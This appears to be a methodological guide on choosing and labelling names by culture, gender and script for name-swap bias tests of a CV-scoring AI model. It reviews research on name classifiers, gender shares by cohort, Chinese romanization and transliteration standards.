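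Name-origin classifiers automate the calculation. Most of them take a reference list, work out how the bearers of each name divide between groups, and return the largest group. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, checked four such tools against the answers of people who had described their own race or ethnicity. Their 19,924 respondents had written articles in sociology, economics and communication journals. The tools' accuracy ranged from 47% to 86%. The best one had very uneven errors:

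| How respondents described themselves | Share the best tool got wrong |
|---|---|
| White, Chinese, Korean or Vietnamese | Under 10% each |
| Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or "other" | Between 55% and 80% each |
| All respondents | 14% |

These rates make the tool look more accurate than it is, because Lockhart and colleagues counted partly correct answers as correct. More data would not remove the problem, because Black and White Americans share many names, such as John Williams, as a result of slavery. Surnames also change at marriage. Among the women whose race the tool got wrong, 15% had published under another surname, compared with 7% of the men. Errors also varied with parental education, in opposite directions for Black and Indian respondents, but the article is inconsistent about which direction applies to which group.

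Some American health agencies infer race from names and home addresses, but adding the address does not guarantee better results. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of 24 states and Puerto Rico in which over 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native had a different label in the official datasets. The labels came from several methods, including inference from names and addresses.

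Classifiers can still be useful for building name lists, because an error about a person is not necessarily an error about a name. An employer or a CV-scoring model with only the name to go on may well classify a Black economist called John Williams as White. Lockhart and colleagues accept name-based inference for studies of how others perceive people, which is close to what name probes are used to study. However, the errors do limit coverage, because a list of the names that the best tool classifies as Black would leave out the names of more than half of the Black scholars in their survey.

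Törnberg's comparison of names with phrases in an embedding model needs no classifier. Its measure is cosine similarity, which is high when the model treats two texts as related. For each group he averaged the embeddings of several phrases, such as "African American person" and "Black American community", into an anchor $a_g$. A name with embedding $v_n$ then gets the score

$$s_g(n) = \cos(v_n, a_g) - \max_{h \neq g} \cos(v_n, a_h)$$

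which is its similarity to the target group minus its similarity to the closest rival. He kept names that passed at least two of three further tests of how clearly they pointed to a single group, and then took the 20 highest-scoring male and 20 highest-scoring female names in each. Arab names also had to be closer to Arab phrases than to South Asian, Jewish and mainstream English ones.

Despite these filters, the Arab list contains Arlene, Alain and Rajesh. The White list contains Andy, although in the mortgage records 39% of people named Andy are Asian and only 53% are White. These mistakes are too few to overturn the study's results. The 19 models he tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 (both 2025), rated people with Arab names hireable 7.6 percentage points more often, on average, than people with White names. If the three misplaced names had no effect, the gap for the other 37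 would be 7.6 × 40/37, or about 8.2 points. But a tester who took only five names from such a list could easily pick one or two misplaced ones.

For GlobalBias, Siddique and colleagues started with about 176,000 first names that a classifier had already labelled by ethnicity and gender, and filtered them to about 35,000. They grouped these by embedding and drew names from clusters in which more than half of the names had the same label. They then asked models to invent a character for each name and to avoid stereotypes. Given a character written by GPT-4o (2024), a simple program could identify which of the 40 groups the name came from 33.3% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. The character's religion was the most useful clue. This is strong evidence that the model responded to the names. But choosing names by embedding is partly circular, as is asking a model to write them, so the result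 probably overstates the response to ordinary names.

Asking native speakers takes longer than any of these methods, but an Arabic speaker would have quickly removed Rajesh. Their judgement is also biased, since someone asked whether a name is "typically Chinese" may reject a real but unusual one. It is better to ask whether the name would be unremarkable for a Chinese accountant aged about thirty, and to have at least two people answer separately. For the CV test, the tester can save them work by first removing names with low distinctiveness.

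### What models do with shared names

Some names pass every check and still belong to several cultures. The most detailed evidence on how models handle such names comes from Pawar and colleagues, who attached 900 first names from 30 countries to questions about food, clothing and traditions. They wrote all the prompts in English because the language of a prompt is itself a strong cue. Four open models generated about 360,000 answers: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse 32B (all 2024), and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (2025). GPT-4o-mini (2024) answered a smaller set, with 15 names per country.

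A larger Llama model then judged whether each answer leaned towards any of the 30 countries, looking mainly at the first suggestion. It agreed with human judges on 91% of a sample of 300 answers. Models sometimes suggest Italian food or American traditions to users who have given no name, so the researchers subtracted this default:

$$\text{Bias}_{\text{adj}}(s,c,m,f) = \frac{1}{N_{s,m,f}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{s,m,f}} \mathbb{1}[r_i(c,m,f)=1] \;-\; \frac{1}{N^{(0)}_{m,f}}\sum_{i=1}^{N^{(0)}_{m,f}} \mathbb{1}[r^{(0)}_i(c,m,f)=1]$$

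Here $s$ is the country the names come from, $c$ the country the judge checks for, $m$ the model and $f$ the topic. The indicator is 1 when answer $i$ leans towards $c$. The first term is the share of answers that lean towards $c$ when the prompt includes a name from $s$, and the second is the share when it includes no name. For clothing, the average share rose from 0.001 without a name to 0.05 with one, an adjusted bias of 0.049. For traditions, it rose from 0.061 to 0.098.

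Japanese and Korean names had especially large effects on Llama and Mistral, as did Russian names on DeepSeek and Aya. GPT-4o-mini responded most to Japanese, Korean, Indian and Turkish names. Swiss, Canadian and Swedish names had negative scores, mainly with Llama and Aya, meaning that the models suggested things from those countries less often than when given no name. These scores can only be slightly negative, because the adjusted bias can't fall below minus the default, which averaged 0.009 to 0.018, depending on the model.

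The bottom of the ranking is also less certain than the top. In Pawar and colleagues' earlier preprint, the countries with negative scores were Ireland, Brazil and the Philippines, and the average defaults were several times higher than in the published version. The published conclusion still mentions those three countries. Korean names had a large effect in both versions.

For names that appear in several countries' lists, the researchers reported how strongly the answers leaned towards each of those countries:

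| Name | Bias towards each country whose list includes the name (%) |
|---|---|
| Maria | Mexico 11.5, US 9.1, Italy 9.0, Spain 4.7, Brazil 3.0, Peru 2.0, Portugal 0.8 |
| Juan | Mexico 13.9, US 11.3, Spain 6.2, Peru 3.0 |
| Ali | Türkiye 7.3, Iran 4.7, Morocco 3.5, Egypt 2.2 |
| Jun | Japan 19.5, China 10.1, Philippines 2.8 |
| Elena | Italy 8.6, Spain 4.4, Russia 1.4 |
| Jason | US 11.1, China 7.2, Canada 0.6 |

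Pawar and colleagues conclude that models tend to tie a shared name to one dominant culture and neglect the others. Ali fits this pattern well, since Türkiye scores far higher than Egypt. Maria fits it less well because three countries have similar scores, although answers for a Portuguese Maria hardly ever lean towards Portuguese culture. Overall, 4% of answers leaned towards a culture when the name was shared, compared with 7% for other names.

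The name Elena could cause a problem in the CV test. In English prompts, these models associated it with Italy about six times as strongly as with Russia, although a native Russian speaker would readily approve it as a Russian name. A distinctiveness score calculated only from the test's three groups would miss the Italian association, because Italy is not one of them.

The researchers also asked the models directly where each name came from, once allowing a list of countries and once allowing only one. They counted how often a model included the right country in its list but then gave a different one as its single answer. This happened for 92.5% of Canadian names, 55% of British and Brazilian names and 20% of Italian ones. The models assigned many of the British and Canadian names to the United States. The researchers call this the flattening of cultural identities.

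For Canada, though, Bayes' rule predicts the same result. Canadians and Americans share many names, and the United States has about eight times as many people, so "American" is the best single guess for most of the shared names. Population can't explain why the models often assigned Mexican names to Spain, which has less than half as many people as Mexico. Perhaps the models were classifying names by where they originated.

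The models' suggestions did not always match these direct answers. When asked to choose a country, models often gave Spain for Mexican names, but their suggestions for Juan leaned more towards Mexico. The direct guess matched the strongest lean in the suggestions for 72.5% of the names shared between countries and had no connection with it for 23.1%. A model's answer to "Where is this name from?" is therefore useful evidence about a name's label, but it is not enough to establish how the model will treat the name in another task.

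### Replacing a nationality with a name

Pelosio and colleagues tested how much of a nationality's effect remains when a name replaces it. They used BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. In one, an estate agent is selling the homes of an Indian family and an Iraqi family, and the question is which home is hard to sell because it smells. The text doesn't indicate the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The researchers replaced the nationalities with names, so the homes belonged to Santhosh's family and Hussein's family. With three random draws from ten names per nationality, they produced 9,240 prompts.

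Their bias score combines how often a model is wrong with how often its guesses match the stereotype:

$$\beta = (1 - \alpha)\left(\frac{2\,n_{\text{stereotype}}}{n_{\text{guess}}} - 1\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of correct answers, $n_{\text{guess}}$ is the number of answers other than "unknown", and $n_{\text{stereotype}}$ is the number of those that match the stereotype. The researchers also divided the error rate with names by the error rate with nationalities to get the share of errors retained. The results for questions without enough information, from six models of the 2024 generation, were:

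| Model | Bias with nationalities | Bias with names | Errors retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.035 | 0.006 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.102 | 0.014 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.107 | 0.035 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.290 | 0.091 | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.046 | 0.012 | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.027 | 92% |

Using names instead of nationalities reduced bias much more than it reduced errors. The share of GPT-4o's wrong guesses that matched the stereotype fell from about 84% with nationalities to about 58% with names, close to the 50% expected by chance. Claude Haiku made nearly as many mistakes with names as with nationalities, but far fewer of them followed the stereotype.

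Pelosio and colleagues conclude that names reduce stereotyping without removing it. Their results also fit another explanation, that the models often failed to associate the names with the intended nationalities. Claude Sonnet's score fell to about a third of its original value, which would also happen if the names evoked the nationalities with full effect in a third of the questions and had no effect in the rest. Some of the nationalities were hard to infer. Noah and Oliver, two of the British names, are just as familiar in the United States, and BBQ itself treats "African" as a nationality. A lower score with names can therefore reflect either weaker stereotyping or weaker signals of nationality, and only a check of which nationalities the models infer from the names could distinguish the two.

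### Adopted names and mixed full names

All the methods so far assume that people have names from their own group, but many don't, often for reasons connected with how others treat them. Gautam and colleagues describe immigrant parents who weigh a name that expresses their identity against one that avoids stigma. The United States, Canada and Australia forced Western names on Indigenous people. Some Chinese people adopt English names that are ordinary nouns, such as Cloud or Billboard, which no list of English names would contain. Gautam and colleagues repeat advice from the 1980s to treat a name as evidence about the people who gave it, as a social group, and not about the person who bears it.

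For the CV test, the most important case is an English given name with a Chinese surname, such as Jason Wang. Kozlowski and colleagues developed a way to combine the two parts of a name that gives more weight to the more informative one. For a given name $x$ and a surname $y$, the weight of the given name is

$$w_x = \frac{f(x)^k}{f(x)^k + f(y)^k}$$

where $f$ measures how unevenly the bearers divide between groups, for example by the standard deviation of the group shares, and $k$ is 1 or 2. Their example is an author called Andy Rodriguez. People named Rodriguez are 94.1% Hispanic, while people named Andy are 53.2% White, 38.8% Asian and 6.4% Hispanic. With the standard deviation and $k = 2$, Andy gets a weight of 0.23 and Rodriguez 0.77. The full name is then 0.23 × 6.4 + 0.77 × 94.1, or about 74% Hispanic.

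The formula is a sensible compromise when the first name and surname suggest different groups, but it works badly when they agree. About 93.4% of people named Juan are Hispanic, and the formula gives Juan Rodriguez a probability of only about 94%, although two strong clues should give more certainty than either one.

A tester can vary the given name and surname separately, so a name probe doesn't need to reduce a mixed name to one number. Suppose the assistant gives the CV 73 points under Emily Baker, 72.5 under Emily Wang and 71 under Xiaomei Wang. The Chinese surname lowers the score by half a point, and the Chinese given name lowers it by another 1.5. A test with only Emily Baker and Xiaomei Wang would show the 2-point difference, but not that applicants who use an English given name avoid most of it.

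The same approach works for the Russian citizen with a Korean surname. Anna Viktorovna Kim has a Russian given name and patronymic, and a surname that most readers will recognise as Korean. The tester should label each part of her name and put her in a separate mixed group with Emily Wang and Fred Yao. Putting her in the Russian group would make that group's results harder to interpret, and leaving her out would ignore an applicant the company may well have. The tester should report the mixed group's scores name by name, since an average over such different combinations would mean very little.

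## Matching names to gender

A gender label, like a cultural label, holds only for a particular country and period. To test the CV-scoring assistant, the tester needs names that belonged mainly to men or mainly to women among people born around 1996, and must check that each name still signals that gender on the finished CV.

### Gender share by country and birth cohort

The gender share of a name is the proportion of its recorded bearers who are women, in a stated country and period:

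$$s_{c,t}(n) = \frac{F_{c,t}(n)}{F_{c,t}(n) + M_{c,t}(n)}$$

Here $F$ and $M$ are the numbers of women and men named $n$ who were born in country $c$ in period $t$. The tester then sets a threshold, say 90%. A name with a share of at least 90% counts as a woman's name, one with a share of at most 10% as a man's name, and the rest as unisex. For the CV test, births from 1994 to 1998 would give steadier figures than births from a single year.

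The cut-offs for different gender labels must not overlap. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) labelled names from American, Canadian and French birth records. It classed a name as neutral in a given year if at least 10% of its bearers were girls and at least 10% were boys, and as female if at least 85% were girls, so a name whose bearers were 87% girls met both rules.

Their examples also show that a name's gender can depend on the period. Victory was a male name in 1933, a female name in 2000 and a neutral one in 2016. Morley went from female to neutral and back between 2013 and 2017, which probably reflects small numbers more than changing taste. If 18 of a name's 20 bearers are women, its female share is 90%, but the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 20}$, or nearly 7 percentage points. With 500 bearers and the same share, it is 1.3 points, so testers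 should set a minimum count as well as a threshold for the share. The American baby-name file leaves out counts below five for girls and boys separately, so a name with 40 girls and 4 boys looks entirely female, although its female share is 91%.

Some sources also contain many more men than women, which lowers every name's female share. Replacing counts with rates corrects this. Suppose a source covers 300,000 women and 700,000 men, and 90 of the women and 70 of the men have a certain name. The raw female share is 90/160, or 56%. But the name occurs 30 times per 100,000 women and 10 times per 100,000 men, so the corrected share is 30/40, or 75%.

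### Andrea and Nicola in two countries

Italian parents tend to give the names Andrea and Nicola to boys and German parents to girls, as Gautam and colleagues point out. With illustrative counts, pooling the two countries hides this completely:

| Name | Country | Women | Men | Gender share | Label at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea | Italy | 3,000 | 97,000 | 3% | Man's name |
| Andrea | Germany | 98,000 | 2,000 | 98% | Woman's name |
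| Andrea | Both | 101,000 | 99,000 | 50.5% | Unisex |
| Nicola | Italy | 2,000 | 38,000 | 5% | Man's name |
| Nicola | Germany | 19,000 | 1,000 | 95% | Woman's name |
| Nicola | Both | 21,000 | 39,000 | 35% | Unisex |

The pooled share is an average of the national shares, weighted by the number of bearers in each country, so it also depends on whom the source covers. If a source had nine Italian Andreas for every German one, the pooled share would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 98, or 12.5%. With a threshold of 85%, Andrea would count as a man's name, which is wrong for nearly every German Andrea.

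In the CV test, Nikita could cause the same problem. It is a man's name in Russia, but American parents have also given it to girls. The gender label should come from Russian name statistics, and a perception test can later show whether the assistant associates the name with the same gender.

Commercial gender tools often pool data across countries by default. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) sent 10,000 romanized Chinese given names to Genderize.io, a service that guesses gender from first names. Without a country setting, it labelled 79% of the names, and 70% of those labels matched the majority gender of the name's bearers. Setting the country to China raised this accuracy by 3.3 percentage points but cut the share of names labelled to 50%.

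Pooling decades has a similar effect. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) selected neutral names for a hiring experiment from American births since 1910. It kept names whose female and male percentages differed by no more than 50 points (25% to 75% female) and took the 25 most common. The paper describes these as the most gender-neutral names, but they are the most popular names from a wide middle range. Because the births are pooled, the rule also can't distinguish a name that was always mixed from one that moved from boys to girls.

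### Where a name carries gender

In English and German, people simply know which given names are for men and which are for women. In Italian, the ending often shows the gender, typically -o for men and -a for women, though Andrea and Nicola are exceptions. In Chinese, the meaning of the characters suggests it. *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research* (Du and Zhang, 2024) uses this division to explain why tools built for Western names do badly on Chinese ones.

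Surnames can mark gender too, as Russian ones do. A tester who combines Russian given names and surnames at random needs both forms of each surname, such as Ivanov for men and Ivanova for women, or the list will contain names like Anna Ivanov. That looks like a mistake on a CV from Moscow, although an American daughter of Russian immigrants may well have the name. The surname can also show the gender of someone whose given name is ambiguous. Sasha is short for both Aleksandr and Aleksandra, but Sasha Ivanova is a woman.

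Icelandic patronymics also have two forms, such as Gunnarsdóttir for women and Gunnarsson for men. In Sweden, names like Samuelsson have become fixed surnames that women have as well. Many Sikh given names, such as Harpreet, are common for both sexes, and are traditionally followed by Singh for men and Kaur for women. A method that calculates gender shares from given names alone would label Harpreet Kaur as unisex. Singh is a weaker sign of gender than Kaur because it is also a family name for many people, including women and non-Sikhs.

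A full Russian name marks gender three times and an English one only once, so a larger gender gap for Russian names may reflect only the stronger signal. The tester could choose Russian-language surnames that have the same form for men and women, such as Shevchenko, but that one suggests Ukrainian descent. It is usually better to keep the natural forms and report that the Russian names carry more gender cues.

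### What romanization removes from Chinese names

In the names 王伟 and 王薇, the character 伟 means "great" and is typical of men, while 薇, the name of a plant, is typical of women. In pinyin, the standard romanization of Mandarin, both names are written Wang Wei when tone marks are omitted. Two English CVs that differ only in these names would therefore be identical, so they can't be used to test for a gender gap.

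Chinese names lose much of their gender information when they are written in Pinyin without tone marks, which reduces thousands of characters to 375 syllables. In the Complexity Science Hub's interactive project *This is Not My Gender*, the average gender score of the characters sharing a syllable explains only 24% of the variation in the scores of individual characters, according to the project's method page, *About Not My Gender*.

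Even the Chinese characters in a name don't reliably indicate gender. The science-fiction author Liu Cixin and the badminton champion Lin Dan are men, but their given names use characters that are more common in women's names. The combination of characters also matters. Bruce Lee's Chinese given name, Xiaolong (小龙), means "little dragon". The character for "little" is slightly more common in women's names, but the two characters together sound strongly male.

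Du and Zhang compared gender prediction from characters and from pinyin on the same 9,800 names from a Chinese census sample. The best model for characters, from earlier work, was correct for 81.47% of them, while their own model for pinyin reached 71.71%. Both were trained on the same 58 million records, so more data is unlikely to close the gap. Three commercial tools got between 31% and 35% of the names wrong or left them unlabelled. In a smaller experiment, converting pinyin back to the most likely characters gave a score of 68%, while methods that used only the pinyin scored 71% to 72%.

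Lost gender cues shrink any gap that a probe can measure. Suppose the assistant guesses each applicant's gender, guesses right with probability $a$ for both sexes, and scores the two genders $\delta$ points apart. The measured gap is then

$$\Delta = (2a - 1)\,\delta$$

If $\delta$ is 2 points and the assistant guesses gender as well as the best classifiers, the gap is about 1.3 points (0.63 × 2) for names in characters and about 0.9 points (0.43 × 2) for names in pinyin. A smaller gender gap for Chinese names on English CVs is therefore not evidence that the assistant treats Chinese men and women more equally.

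Chinese readers may not recover the missing information. In *The Legibility Gap*, Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026) asked people to pick scholars for an advertisement, told some of them what share of their picks were women, and let everyone pick one more. Among Chinese and South Korean participants, this feedback raised the share who picked a Western woman from 7.8% to 17.7%. The share who picked a Chinese or Korean woman barely changed, from 8.1% to 9.0%. The researchers conclude that women benefit only if their names look female in English, whatever the reader's culture.

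For the CV test, the tester should choose each name's characters first and label those by gender. The *Chinese Name Database 1930-2008* gives the frequency of 2,614 name characters separately for men and women in six birth cohorts, including one for the 1990s. A native speaker still needs to check two-character names because the database counts each character separately. The label applies to the name as written in characters. The pinyin version needs its own gender share, calculated over everyone whose name has that spelling, and many names will be unisex in pinyin.

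### When the rest of the text shows gender

Even a well-labelled name can clash with the text around it. In Russian, past-tense verbs agree with the subject in gender, so a man writes "работал бухгалтером" ("worked as an accountant") and a woman "работала бухгалтером". If the tester puts Anna Ivanova's name on a CV written with "работал", the CV contradicts itself, and the assistant may score it lower because of the apparent error. If every version uses the correct form, the verbs reveal the person's gender even when the name doesn't.

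Case endings are easier to overlook. "Оцените резюме Ван Вэя" and "Оцените резюме Ван Вэй" both mean "Assess Wang Wei's CV", but the first refers to a man and the second to a woman. A program that pastes the basic form of the name into this sentence marks every Wang Wei as a woman. Putting the name in a separate field, as in "Имя: Ван Вэй" ("Name: Wang Wei"), avoids the problem.

In any language, facts in a text can contradict the gender a name suggests. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, removed the names and pronouns from real biographies, inserted different first names, and asked models for the person's occupation. In one of their published examples, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) correctly identified a dietitian under the names Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie but called her a personal trainer under Duc, Hunter and Dakota. The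 biography still mentions her pregnancy and "becoming a new mom", which contradicts the men's names, so the example is weak evidence of bias. The study's averages are more reliable because they cover equal numbers of men's and women's biographies.

Three checks will catch most of these problems:

- Fill in the template with a man's and a woman's name from each group, have a native speaker correct the grammar, and compare the versions word by word. Any other word that differs is a gender cue.
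- Replace the name with "X" and ask the model repeatedly whether the applicant is a man or a woman. Then ask the same about "an accountant" with no CV. If the answers differ, something in the CV suggests a gender.
- Search for titles, maternity leave, military service, single-sex schools and clubs.

The tester can then rewrite the Russian CV without gendered forms by using the present tense ("веду отчётность", "I handle the reporting") or replacing verbs with nouns. Alternatively, the tester can make the grammar agree with each name and report the result as the combined effect of name and grammar.

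### What models read from a name

Models pick up gender from names, and it often strongly affects their output. In Bhetwal and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank test, the gender a name suggested mattered more than the name's popularity or the age or race it suggested.

An and colleagues measured how closely this reading follows real usage. They took 470 American first names in ten bands of gender share and asked four small open models from 2024 whether a person with each name was male or female. The probability of "female" rose with the gender share, with correlations of 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 for Mistral-7B. They also compared each name's embedding with a direction calculated from word pairs such as "she" and "he". That measure followed gender share less closely, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.40.

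The models were more likely to treat Jody as a female name when Jody was called a nurse, and as a male name when Jody was called a comedian. Adding an occupation shifted names with a mixed gender share most, while strongly gendered names mostly did not shift, except in OLMo-7B. Names also affected how well Llama recognised occupations. It recognised pastors more often under men's names and dietitians more often under women's, with correlations of −0.55 and 0.68 between a name's gender share and the rate of correct answers. For accountants the correlation was only −0.10, so accountant is a fairly neutral occupation to use in the CV test. Even so, the tester should ask the model about unisex names within the CV as well as on their own.

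Models do much worse at recognising neutral names. Using American names, You et al. found that GPT-3.5 labelled 92% of male names and 97% of female names correctly, but only 16% of neutral ones. Llama 2 labelled almost every name neutral. Giving the models a birth year didn't reliably help, and Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on neutral names fell from 30% to 7%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the results suggest that even a careful label based on birth cohort may not match the gender a model assigns to a name.

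Gerszberg and colleagues signalled gender on the same 120 résumés in two ways, by using 25 men's and 25 women's names and by adding "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" to their 25 neutral names. Across models from 2023 and 2024, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, yet most models offered them lower pay. For Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the pay difference was about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names.

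Pronouns make gender explicit, which could explain the larger difference. But age may also play a part, because the gendered names were popular in the 2000s, while the neutral ones came from a century of births. The pronoun design has the advantage of using the same name in every condition, but few applicants put pronouns in brackets after their names, and those who do may be signalling something besides gender.

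In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2025) reversed the usual test by having models choose the names. They described a person by academic field, profession, favourite colour or sport, and asked for a suitable Persian name, or an English name when the prompt was in English. Persian suits this design because its pronouns don't show gender. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen QwQ 32B each answered 96 prompts 100 times per language. The models chose almost no women's names for engineers, plumbers and carpenters in either language.

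The comparison between the languages is less clear. The abstract reports greater disparities in Persian, but the study's own index was higher in English for every model except Gemini. For $N$ categories with female shares $p_i$, the index is

$$\text{DS-GSI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |2p_i - 1|$$

The index measures distance from an even split in either direction. Suppose two professions each get 10% women's names in Persian, while in English one gets 5% and the other 95%. The index is 0.8 for Persian and 0.9 for English, although Persian has far fewer women's names overall. Which language shows more disparity therefore depends on whether "disparity" means distance from an even split or a shortage of women's names.

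Labelling errors complicate the comparison further. The two gender tools disagreed on 13.16% of the Persian names but only 3.48% of the English ones, and the researchers settled these cases with Iran's official name register. If a share $e$ of labels is wrong, equally in both directions, the index is multiplied by $1 - 2e$. If 5% of Persian labels and 2% of English labels were wrong, the factors would be 0.90 and 0.96, so Persian would look less skewed than English even if the models behaved identically in both languages.

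### Unisex names, missing data and non-binary people

Testers usually treat names of unclear gender like names of unclear culture, giving them the majority label or leaving them out.

Majority labelling gives each name the gender of most of its bearers. Miaoran, an example from Gautam and colleagues, is 60% female, so it is labelled female, which misgenders the 40% of its bearers who are men. Some tools assign names with no data the more common gender in the dataset. If that is male, they misgender every woman with such a name and no men. In Lockhart and colleagues' survey of scholars, even the best gender tool misgendered 43% of Chinese women.

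Excluding names that a tool cannot match to a gender removes far more names from some groups than from others. Wang and colleagues ran a gender tool on the names of 4.5 million scientists. The tool assigned a gender to around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names but only about 10% of Chinese, Korean, Thai and Indonesian ones.

Language models make the same selection when they leave names unlabelled. In Pipal and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) left 92% of the romanized Chinese names unlabelled and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) left 72%. Haiku agreed with the majority gender on 85% of the names it labelled and Gemini on 88%, compared with 70% for Genderize.io. But Haiku and Genderize.io were equally accurate on the 735 names that both labelled, so Haiku's advantage came from skipping the hard names.

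Excluding unisex names from a name probe leaves only strongly gendered names, which tend to produce larger effects. It is better to keep some unisex names and plot the assistant's score against the share of each name's bearers who are women. If the score changes steadily from men's names through unisex names to women's names, gender is a more likely explanation than a few odd names at either end.

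Unisex names are not a stand-in for non-binary people. Most people called Jordan or Riley are men or women, and most registers record only two sexes. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which only half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names chose a neutral one. A binary label is wrong for every non-binary person, and all the tools that Lockhart and colleagues tested misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents. To learn how the assistant treats non-binary applicants, the company would have to state their gender explicitly, for example with pronouns, as Gerszberg and colleagues did. Even that may not work with every model. In their study, hiring decisions for "they/them" candidates followed no consistent pattern, and the researchers suspect that some models didn't fully understand the pronouns.

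## Writing the names in another script

To test the CV-scoring assistant in English and Russian, the tester needs every name on the list in both Latin and Cyrillic script. The name Emily Baker has no native Cyrillic spelling, and 王伟 is originally written in neither alphabet. Careless conversion can turn either into a name that nobody has.

### Looking the spelling up first

A tester can work through the list in four steps:

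1. Look for the attested form in the target script, for example in newspapers, a name database or real CVs.
2. If there is none, apply a published transliteration standard and write down which one.
3. Ask someone who grew up reading the target script whether the result looks like a real person's name.
4. Record every variant that turns up, with its source.

The parts of a name are easier to look up than the whole. No database has a Cyrillic spelling for an invented Emily Baker, but Russian texts mention many Emilys and Bakers. The tester can collect the Russian spellings for fifty Emilys, take the most common one (Эмили), and do the same for Baker (Бейкер).

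The right spelling also depends on a name's language of origin. *Sideways Transliteration* (2019) gives the example of Hebrew, where the French name Henri and the English name Henry need different spellings. In Russian, Wang becomes Ван if the name is Chinese, but a program that takes it for an English surname may write something like Вэнг. Mixed names such as Jason Wang are especially prone to this error, because the given name follows English rules and the surname follows Chinese rules.

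The native reader needs more specific criteria than whether the name "looks fine". Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, audited several hundred names in Indian scripts, and their criteria suit most lists. They rejected entries that contained a remark in brackets, two names joined together or a title such as "Dr.", and entries that copied the Latin spelling character by character. They also checked that each name used only one script. That matters for Russian too, because the Latin A and the Cyrillic А look identical but are different characters to a model.

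### Why one name has many spellings

Written Arabic normally leaves out short vowels. *Proper Noun Diacritization for Arabic Wikipedia* (Bondok, Nassar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of عمان, which can be Oman or Amman. The name محمد is written with four consonants, m-h-m-d, so anyone who writes it in Latin letters has to add the vowels and decide whether to double the second m. The results include Mohammed, Muhammad, Mohamed and Mohammad. These spellings are not interchangeable in a probe because, for example, Mohamed is common in Egypt and North Africa, and Muhammad in Pakistan and Indonesia. *TRANSLIT* (Benites, Duivesteijn and colleagues, 2020) reports about 140 spellings for the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi.

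Software can't reliably fill in the vowels. Bondok and colleagues tested GPT-4o (2024) on names from Arabic Wikipedia, mostly place names, giving it 80 worked examples. It restored the vowels correctly for 55.9% of the names from the Arabic alone and for 73.0% when they also gave it the English form. Two human annotators agreed on 92.4% of a sample, so some names have more than one defensible reading.

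Pinyin without tone marks removes gender cues and also merges surnames, so 李, 黎 and 厉 all become Li. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of transliteration in language technology, warns that writing Chinese in Latin letters removes meaning and can make models perform worse.

Japanese names are ambiguous both when converted from characters to the Latin alphabet and when converted back. About 60% of the Chinese characters used in Japanese have several readings, compared with about 10% of characters in Chinese, according to *YOMI-Bench* (2026). A woman who writes her name 裕子 may be Yūko or Hiroko, and only she can confirm which. *Gendec* (Pham et al., 2023) found that most romanized Japanese names correspond to fewer than 20 written forms, but many correspond to more than 100.

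Japanese also has a separate script, katakana, for most foreign names, so a reader can tell from the script alone that エミリー・ベイカー (Emily Baker) is foreign. The Japanese press even used katakana for Alberto Fujimori, a president of Peru with Japanese parents, although his surname has an ordinary Japanese form, 藤森. A tester who converts Japanese names into katakana to make them uniform therefore adds a cue that the people named are foreign.

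Russian has several romanization standards. Юлия becomes Ûliâ under the international standard ISO 9, Yuliya under the system used by the American and British geographical names boards, and Iuliia in current Russian passports. Newspapers mostly write Yulia, and some women named Юлия prefer Julia. Benites and colleagues point out that the ISO rules don't cover every pair of languages and that people apply them inconsistently. Горбачёв, for example, appears as Gorbachev, Gorbachov and Gorbachyov.

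Thai spelling reflects a word's history as well as its sound. The man's name Somsak, สมศักดิ์, spells its two s sounds with different letters and ends in a silent letter. A program that converts the name into Thai script by sound alone will miss both. In the other direction, Thailand's official romanization turns the late king's name into Phumiphon, but the attested form, which the king himself used, is Bhumibol.

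### Databases, rules and language models

Wikidata is a useful source of spellings, because one person's entry can give the name in dozens of languages, but it has too many famous people to be a good source of names. *ParaNames 1.0* (Sälevä and Lignos, 2024) collects 140 million names from Wikidata, in more than 400 languages, for 16.8 million people, places and organisations (about 10 million are people). Sälevä and Lignos removed names in the wrong script, such as "Canada" in Latin letters listed as Russian, and deleted remarks in brackets.

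Sälevä and Lignos kept only the main spelling of each name per language in ParaNames, because Wikidata's lists of alternative names mix real variants with nicknames such as "Notorious RBG" for the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. They also warn that some labels may have been copied blindly from English. Their script filter catches such copies in Russian but not in Swedish, which also uses the Latin script. *Mining Wikidata for Name Resources for African Languages* (2021) describes many suspect Latin-script labels in Amharic and Tigrinya, which use a different script.

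TRANSLIT is better for collecting variants. Benites and colleagues built it from news reports, place-name data and Wikipedia, and it has about 1.6 million entries with 3 million variants in more than 180 languages. The data are noisy and include, for example, a German phrase meaning "of the parliament" listed as a person. The team also trained a program that judged with about 92% accuracy whether two strings were variants of one name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) points out that such a match shows only that two strings are plausible renderings of each other, not that they refer to the same person.

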